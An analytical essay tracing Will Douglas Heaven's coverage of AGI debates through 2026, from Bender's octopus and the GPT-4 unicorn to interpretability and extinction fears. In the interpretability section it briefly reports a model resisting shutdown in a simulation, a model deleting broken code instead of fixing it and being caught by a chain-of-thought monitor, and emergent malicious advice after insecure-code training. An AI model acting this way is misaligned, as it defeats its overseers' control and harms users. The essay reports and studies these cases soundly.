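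Bender's more serious argument comes from a 2020 paper with the linguist Alexander Koller. In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus that knows no English but is brilliant at statistics taps the cable and learns which words tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and replies to one of the islanders in her friend's place. It manages small talk well, but then she describes a coconut catapult and asks her friend to build one too. The octopus can reply "Okay, cool idea!" but doesn't know what a coconut is. When a bear attacks her and she calls for help, it can't give any. Bender and Koller conclude that a system that learns only from text learns the form of language but not its meaning.

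The story contains two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that a system like the octopus will fail when something new comes up. People can test this prediction, and the result depends on how much the system has read. The octopus has seen one pair's messages, whereas an LLM has seen a large part of the internet, including a great deal about catapults and bears. The second claim is that words have no meaning for a system that has never connected them to the world. Good answers cannot refute this, because on Bender's view the octopus would lack meaning however well it replied.

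### The unicorn

Sébastien Bubeck of Microsoft Research, by contrast, thought some answers were good enough to show reasoning. He had been skeptical of LLMs and had failed to get them to solve school problems such as finding x and y when xy = 0. Then OpenAI gave Microsoft an early version of GPT-4, which solved them. Since such problems are all over the internet, Bubeck and his colleagues looked for tasks they believed were new. GPT-4 wrote a proof in verse that there are infinitely many prime numbers. It also wrote code to add a horn to a cartoon unicorn drawn in LaTeX, a system in which users describe a picture in text commands. Bubeck argues that to put the horn in the right place, GPT-4 had to work out from the commands which shapes made up the head. In March 2023 the team published its results as "Sparks of artificial general intelligence".

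Other researchers soon found online forums about drawing animals in LaTeX. Bubeck replied that his team knew of them and had searched the internet for every query in the paper. Such a search can rule out an exact copy, but the training data could still have included many similar drawings, and outsiders could not inspect it. Still, if GPT-4 put a horn on the unicorn by combining what it had learned from other animals, that is close to generalization.

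A bigger problem was that nobody outside the two companies could repeat the experiments, because the public version of GPT-4 had guardrails that, as Bubeck admits, restricted its abilities. One group tried the unicorn in another graphics language, Processing. The public GPT-4 drew a passable unicorn but could not rotate it by 90 degrees. This failure is revealing because the rotation requires no knowledge of unicorns, only replacing each point (x, y) with (−y, x). But the group used a different model and a different language, so its result casts doubt on the original without refuting it.

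The Sparks team had also asked GPT-4 for a stable way to pile up some household objects, among them a laptop, a nail and nine eggs, and it gave a sensible plan. Heaven reports that Mitchell tried a similar puzzle with pudding, a marshmallow, a toothpick and a full glass of water. GPT-4 suggested balancing the glass on the marshmallow. The paper concedes that its approach was not rigorous, and Microsoft has an interest in selling GPT-4. The paper is therefore fair evidence of surprising abilities but poor evidence for anything as large as AGI.

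Heaven thinks that disputes like this one are partly about worldviews. He describes how Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres group seven overlapping movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Their goals include enhancing human beings, abolishing death, settling space and safeguarding the far future. Gebru and Torres link several of the movements to 20th-century eugenics and fear that they draw resources away from people alive now. Heaven adds that few people would accept these beliefs in full. The label also covers people who want opposite things. The investor Marc Andreessen calls building AI a moral obligation, while Hinton is afraid of it, so the label does little to show which of them is right.

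At the end of *What is AI?*, Heaven gives his own view that AI is an idea and "a kind of wish fulfillment" rather than one thing. He asks people to agree on what they don't know and stop calling each other names. The unicorn dispute suggests that people can agree on what AI can do without agreeing on what it is. Nobody denied that GPT-4 had added the horn, or that the public version had failed to rotate its drawing. Access to the early model and its training data would have settled most of the remaining questions of fact without anyone having to define "AI".

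Terminology matters when people decide what a result is evidence of. Ellie Pavlick, who studies neural networks at Brown University, told Heaven that behavior is the only thing researchers can measure reliably and that any further claim requires a theoretical commitment. Bender and Hanna later mocked a paper on AGI from Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio and others as a "paper shaped object". They think AGI is too vague to be a valid engineering goal, and this objection doesn't depend on how well models score.

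### Looking inside

Pavlick's own research shows how another kind of evidence might help. Her team found that one model used the same internal encoding to get from France to Paris as from Poland to Warsaw. When Heaven said this sounded almost smart, she answered that it was literally a lookup table. But the model had learned the table from text, without a programmer writing it.

Such research is called interpretability, and Heaven returned to it in "The new biologists", a feature in MIT Technology Review's *10 Breakthrough Technologies* (2026) issue. He explains that a running model uses its parameters to calculate further numbers, called activations, which pass from one part to the next like signals in a brain. Anthropic trains a second, more transparent network, called a sparse autoencoder, to mimic the model it wants to study. In 2024 the company found a part of its model Claude 3 Sonnet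 that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers boosted the numbers there, Claude mentioned the bridge in almost every answer and even described itself as the bridge. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (March 2025) then followed activations through a model during a task.

The tracing may explain the inconsistency that had troubled testers in 2023. Anthropic found that Claude uses one part of itself to answer that bananas are yellow and another to judge that the sentence "Bananas are yellow" is true, and parts that work separately can disagree. Joshua Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, compared this to a book with praise for pizza on one page and for pasta on another. It makes no sense to ask what the book really thinks. If that is right, a single test score may not describe any stable ability.

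Researchers have also explained some alarming behavior. In 2025 one team found that training a model to write insecure code made it behave maliciously in general. It even recommended a hit man to a user with an unwanted spouse. OpenAI researchers compared models with and without such training and found ten parts that seemed to represent toxic or sarcastic personas from the internet. The training had boosted all ten. At Google DeepMind, Neel Nanda and his colleagues examined reports that Gemini had prevented people from turning it off in a simulation. They concluded that it was confused about which instruction mattered more, and it complied once they told it that the shutdown came first. These cases bear directly on the fears of 2023, because they suggest that bad behavior is easier to cause by accident than anyone had expected and that one apparent rebellion was a misunderstanding.

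A simpler method is to read the notes that newer "reasoning" models write as they work through a problem. OpenAI uses a second model to scan these notes, and caught one model deleting broken code instead of fixing it. Heaven warns that this method may stop working, because further training tends to make the notes shorter and harder to read. Nanda objects that Anthropic's method reveals the workings of the copy, not of the model that people use.

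One way around Nanda's objection is to build a model that is easier to understand. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes a model with few internal connections. To close a quotation in computer code, the model finds the opening quotation mark, copies its type, single or double, and predicts the matching mark. The small circuit that does this still works when researchers remove the rest of the model, and the model fails when they delete the circuit. Ullman had asked for this kind of explanation, but this one covers only a very simple skill, and OpenAI found more complicated behavior harder to explain completely.

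Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht (2026) argue in *Reify This* that interpretability research rests on mistaking statistical artifacts for real things. Their warning applies well to a label like "toxic persona", which is a human reading of a set of numbers, but less well to the quotation circuit. Deleting that circuit stops the model from doing its job, which should not happen if the circuit were only an artifact.

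In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who got better answers out of GPT-3 in 2020 and now works at the startup Goodfire, argued that researchers may not need the copies. They had turned to them partly because a neuron in an old image-recognition model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which suggested that networks packed unrelated concepts together at random. In an MIT Technology Review article that *Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes, Cammarata says the neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* adds that almost none of the neurons in that model's last layer were easy to interpret, but that ordinary design improvements raise the share to between 99 and 100 percent. The essay extends the claim, as a working hypothesis, to most neurons in language models with trillions of parameters.

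Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch, and Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it greatly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models. Cammarata concedes that even if he is right about single neurons, it is still unclear how much depends on combinations of them.

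## 2025 and 2026: AGI as a conspiracy theory, and whether AI could kill everyone

In Science Friday's *What Artificial General Intelligence Could Mean For Our Future* (April 2025), the radio host asked Heaven what AGI means, and he answered, "I have no idea." He then gave the usual definition, a system that can match people at cognitive tasks, but added that nobody has settled what a cognitive task is, how many the system has to manage, or what doing them "as well as a human" would involve.

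The other guest was Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in ethical and explainable AI. She thought companies leave the term "AGI" vague on purpose, so that people fill in the story and scare themselves. She also said that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to call a system AGI once it had earned $200 billion in revenue. Heaven said this was probably the best definition available, since at least it was precise. Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* describes the threshold in the leaked agreement as $100 billion in profit. A company could reach either figure by selling a very good narrow product.

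Heaven told the program that he did not expect AGI soon, but he expected some company to declare that it had built it. It bothered him that doomsday scenarios sounded inevitable, because people don't have to build such a machine or give it any power. He worried that saying so made him sound like a "naysaying crank" even though he had championed AI for more than a decade. Six months later he made the case against AGI at length.

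### The October 2025 essay

"How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time" appeared on October 30, 2025, in an MIT Technology Review series on conspiracy thinking. Heaven claims that AGI is "a lot like a conspiracy theory". He concedes that it isn't exactly one, and says he doesn't mean by the comparison to dismiss the results that believers in AGI have achieved. He wants to explain how an idea that most researchers laughed at came to dominate an industry.

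Personal contacts are part of the explanation. Ben Goertzel, whose 2007 book gave AGI its name, did some work for the investor Peter Thiel's hedge fund and spent a day in San Francisco trying to interest him in the idea. Thiel was also hearing from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had co-founded a nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thought AGI would kill everybody. Yudkowsky reportedly introduced Thiel to the founders of DeepMind. Thiel became one of the company's first big investors and later helped set up OpenAI. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom put Yudkowsky's worries into a respectable book, *Superintelligence*, which Bill Gates and Elon Musk read. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. If this account is right, the people who warned about AGI helped to get it funded.

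Heaven then says that a conspiracy theory needs a scheme flexible enough to survive failed predictions, a better future that depends on uncovering hidden truths, and a hope of salvation from the horrors of the world.

Heaven first points to the definition of AGI as evidence that the idea is flexible. In 2023 a team at Google DeepMind sorted the definitions then in use and found that some required a machine to learn, some to make money and some to have a body and perhaps make coffee. A prediction about something so loosely defined is hard to prove wrong. Heaven's main example is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 after months of hype and which struck many people as more of the same. Believers moved their predicted dates back rather than conclude that AGI was unattainable, or unattainable with a language model. Jeremy Cohen of McMaster University in Canada, who studies conspiracy beliefs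 among technologists, calls this selective use of evidence a hallmark of conspiracy thinking. He once studied a community in Arizona whose members believed they were immortal and explained every death among them as a kind of suicide.

GPT-5 is a much weaker example than the immortals. A member of the Arizona community had an explanation ready for every possible death, whereas moving back the date for AGI can be a reasonable response to a disappointing model, provided that doubt about whether AGI will come at all also grows. Suppose someone gives AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving soon, a 30 percent chance of arriving later and a 20 percent chance of never arriving. If a disappointing new model is half as likely when AGI is coming soon as it is otherwise, that person should respond to one by lowering "soon" to 33 percent and raising "later" to 40 percent and "never" to 27 percent. Heaven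 reports that the predicted dates moved back, but not whether people also became more doubtful that AGI would ever arrive.

The charge fits some predictions of doom better. Heaven says that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 bestseller by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes wild claims with little evidence. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes the book for relying on parables and analogies and offering no theory that data could refute. The review by Kraus (2025), *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, is milder.

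Heaven sees the conspiracy theorist's belief in hidden truths in the way AGI believers talk. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published "Situational Awareness", a 165-page manifesto whose message, by Heaven's account, is that a reader either sees what is coming or doesn't. Goertzel told Heaven that pundits had also explained why human flight would never happen, and that most people believe only what is in front of them. Heaven says that researchers who take AGI for granted talk as if they know something he doesn't, but none of them has ever been able to tell him what it is.

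The hope of salvation is evident in what AI leaders say. Altman promises abundance, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind talks of colonizing the galaxy. Many believers expect a single moment, often called the Singularity, when AI begins to improve itself and everything changes. Shannon Vallor, who studies the ethics of technology at the University of Edinburgh, thinks AGI gives hope to people who no longer expect ordinary progress to improve their lives. Kelly Joyce, a sociologist at the University of North Carolina, takes the more mundane view that the industry has always promised too much.

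Joyce's explanation covers most of the same facts without comparing AGI to a conspiracy theory. Mind Matters' *At tech mag*, an admiring article from a center that promotes human exceptionalism, argues that AGI counts as a conspiracy theory and not just a sales job because its enthusiasts sincerely believe in it and ignore everything that counts against them, which is more than Heaven showed. Genetic Literacy Project's *The fear that AI machines will soon be smarter than humans* (2025) also drops Heaven's qualification, calling the fear "just another conspiracy theory" in its full headline.

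Heaven ends by suggesting that the people with the most power are the ones promoting the AGI conspiracy theory, whereas conspiracy theorists usually accuse a secret group of controlling events. A senior executive at an AI company told the magazine that AGI always has to be six months to a year away, because the company couldn't recruit from Jane Street, a trading firm, if it were further off, and there would be little point in joining if it were nearly here. The remark is anonymous and may be partly a joke, but it describes an ordinary commercial incentive that doesn't need to be secret.

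### What the belief costs

Heaven argues that belief in AGI has distorted both investment and policy. In September 2025 OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia announced a partnership worth up to $100 billion, with at least 10 gigawatts of computing capacity. Two weeks later OpenAI made a deal with another chipmaker, AMD, for six gigawatts more. Christopher Symons, chief AI scientist at the health-care company Lirio, calls spending so much on something nebulous a huge missed opportunity when there are real problems to solve. David Krueger, a researcher at the University of Montreal who firmly expects AGI, agrees that pursuing it has led the industry to neglect uses such as better health care.

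The sums are real, but belief in AGI does not account for all of the spending. The same data centers run chatbots that hundreds of millions of people already use, and OpenAI would have needed many data centers even if nobody there had believed in AGI. It is also unclear whether investors would otherwise have put the money into medicine.

Tina Law of the University of California, Davis, repeats the worry of 2023 that talk of extinction crowds out present harms such as inequality. More originally, she says that when companies present a technology as certain to arrive, people doubt whether they can resist it as well as whether they should. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a close reading of two essays about AGI, shows how this can work. In one, Altman begins the story of AI with people learning to melt sand, which makes a long series of corporate decisions look like the natural course of history.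 The paper is good evidence of what Altman wrote, but not of whether it made anyone give up resisting. Milton Mueller of the Georgia Institute of Technology fears the effect on foreign policy, because governments that compare AGI to the atomic bomb will think that whoever gets it first will rule everyone else.

### Replies to the essay

Krueger gave the sharpest reply in the essay. When Heaven suggested that AGI sounded like an article of faith, Krueger said, "I think that's completely backwards." He expects AGI in about five years, and he sees the belief that it won't come as the article of faith. He granted that nobody knows for sure, but saw no obvious reason why it wouldn't arrive. This is a fair answer to anyone who rules AGI out, but the lack of an obvious obstacle doesn't make five years a good estimate.

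A more basic objection is that how people believe something has no bearing on whether it is true. An anonymous commenter under a repost of the essay agreed that chanting "Feel the AGI!" at team meetings, as Ilya Sutskever reportedly had OpenAI's staff do, was cult behavior. But the commenter added that tribal people will latch on to any concept, and "We cannot mistake those obvious delusions for the general concept." The commenter is right, and Heaven's three marks do not overcome this objection. People had dreamed of flight for centuries, often foolishly, before anyone built an airplane. The parallel with conspiracy theories may explain why belief in AGI spread faster than the evidence for it, but it does not help anyone estimate whether engineers can build AGI.

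Near the end, Heaven does offer one argument about feasibility. He says the case for AGI treats intelligence as a commodity that companies can get more of with enough data or computing power. He replies that intelligence isn't a quantity anyone can just increase, since some Nobel Prize winners are bad at playing the piano or looking after their children. This is a good objection to ranking every mind on one scale, but AGI as Heaven defines it doesn't need such a scale. A machine that matched people at a thousand separate tasks would qualify even if the abilities involved had nothing in common, and a developer could improve them one by one. The commenter made the related point that computers could outdo people by being faster or more numerous without being any smarter.

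*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) makes the kind of argument that the essay lacks. It argues that AGI is impossible because mathematics cannot adequately model the systems that engineers would have to model to produce it. It also addresses the two main objections, that a brain is a physical system and so a computer could in principle do whatever a brain does, and that rising benchmark scores show general abilities accumulating. Whether the thesis is right does not depend on how soberly people in Silicon Valley think about AGI.

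### The hype correction

In December 2025 Heaven wrote the opening essay for MIT Technology Review's "Hype Correction" package, which a blog republished as *The Great (And Inevitable) AI Hype Correction of 2025*. He is more careful with evidence in it than he was in October. An MIT study that July had reported that 95 percent of businesses that tried AI got no value from it. Heaven points out that the researchers counted a custom-built system as a failure if it had not grown beyond a pilot within six months. They also left out employees' use of their own chatbot accounts, which occurred at around 90 percent of the companies surveyed. In a study by the freelance marketplace Upwork, AI agents failed many straightforward tasks on their own but did far better alongside people who knew the job.

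He also changed his tone about GPT-5, and his view was now close to what a believer would have told him in October. He still thought the model had disappointed people, and he compared new models to new smartphones, which only superfans can tell from last year's. But he noted that OpenAI had released its first "reasoning" models, o1 and o3, not long before, and wrote that this didn't sound like hitting a wall to him.

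Heaven was firmer than ever about language models, writing that it had become "obvious" that they were not the doorway to AGI. He cited Sutskever, who had said in November that such models generalize dramatically worse than people do. A model might learn to solve a thousand different algebra problems without learning how to solve algebra problems in general. Heaven also cited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's view that chatbots are better than the average person at many things but not better than an expert, which would explain why they were popular with consumers but had not upended the economy.

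### What happened in 2026

Results in mathematics soon cast doubt on these claims. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026). In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), although a mathematician disputes how much credit OpenAI deserves. The results don't prove that language models lead to AGI, but it is no longer obvious that they don't. Karpathy's distinction between the average person and the expert has also not held true in mathematics.

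Some evidence also emerged for the idea of AI that improves AI, which Heaven had treated as part of the salvation story. Jon Lindsay likewise compares talk of AGI to belief in the end times in Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (November 2025), but he pointed out that developers at Anthropic were already using Claude to help write new versions of Claude. He called it "a big if" whether people could leave the process entirely. After examining the company's internal data, the independent evaluator METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. A doubling is far from the Singularity, but Vallor's remark in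 Heaven's October 2025 essay that "we really don't have any evidence" for the approach of AGI now looks too strong.

METR's report also bears on Heaven's complaint that insiders seem to know something they can't explain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster. So some insiders do have evidence that outsiders lack. This makes their confidence easier to understand, but everyone else is still being asked, much as Heaven was in 2025, to trust people with a great deal of money at stake.

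Other results from the same month support the doubters. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. A model can try thousands of approaches to a proof until one is valid, but there is no such check for a research report, whose author has to judge what matters. If that explains the difference, Heaven was right that AI had not become a substitute for skilled employees in general, but wrong to expect language models' trouble with generalizing to show up everywhere.

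None of this shows whether AGI has arrived. A system that can settle a problem from 1946 but can't write an acceptable report for a small research group is AGI by some of the definitions DeepMind collected and not by others. Heaven's complaint about the word still holds in late 2026, and is arguably stronger than it was in April 2025, because people now disagree about what to call systems that already exist.

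### The extinction debate of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, publicly resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His post had more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science research, backed him and estimated the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 percent. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies and countries to cooperate in pacing AI development. Amodei also wrote that AI might be able to take over the whole internet in six to twelve months, according to Franzen's *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026).

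Franzen was more afraid of people who would use AI to oppress and kill others. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, went further and called extinction by AI a story that the industry had imposed. Ball's claim is close to the twist in Heaven's October essay. It fits Amodei, who runs a company, better than Coxon, who had just left one.

MIT Technology Review held a half-hour online event for subscribers on whether AI would really kill everyone, and the audience sent in more questions than there was time to answer. On September 18 the magazine published "Could AI really kill us all? Your questions, answered," which opens with the question "Am I going to die?" and contains written answers by Heaven and Grace Huckins, an AI reporter at the magazine.

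Huckins replied that it would happen eventually and that AI could well be the cause. AI-equipped drones were already killing people in Ukraine, and she expected AI-assisted cyberattacks on hospitals to do the same before long. She thought it unlikely that AI would kill everyone. But she took seriously the "doomers", as people call those who expect catastrophe, because they had been uncomfortably accurate in recent years about what AI would be able to do and how hard it would be to align.

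This is a sensible way to use a track record, although Huckins does not list the predictions, so readers can't count the misses. The track record also qualifies the complaint that the pessimists' claims are unfalsifiable. Their forecasts about capabilities could have failed, and by her account many did not, but nobody can check the forecast of extinction in advance.

Huckins signed that answer. A different answer follows, presumably Heaven's, since the magazine names only the two of them as respondents. Its author puts the chance of dying because of AI above zero and suggests several ways it could happen. A swarm of AI agents might attack critical infrastructure, which no longer seems as far-fetched as it once did. An AI-designed pathogen might spread, or the world economy might collapse and bring war and famine, though the author considers both unlikely. But the author flatly rejects the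 idea that AI will kill everyone, saying that a situation in which it could do so belongs to apocalyptic science fiction.

If these are Heaven's words, his views had shifted since April 2025, when he complained that doomsday scenarios derailed more interesting conversations. He now listed ways AI could kill people and took at least one more seriously than before. But his view on extinction had not changed, and he was more categorical than Huckins. There is a good argument for being skeptical about extinction, because a pathogen or a famine that killed a billion people would still leave billions alive, and the pessimists have to explain what would kill the rest. But a resemblance to science fiction is a poor reason for certainty, especially since he had just admitted that a swarm of AI agents attacking infrastructure used to sound far-fetched too.
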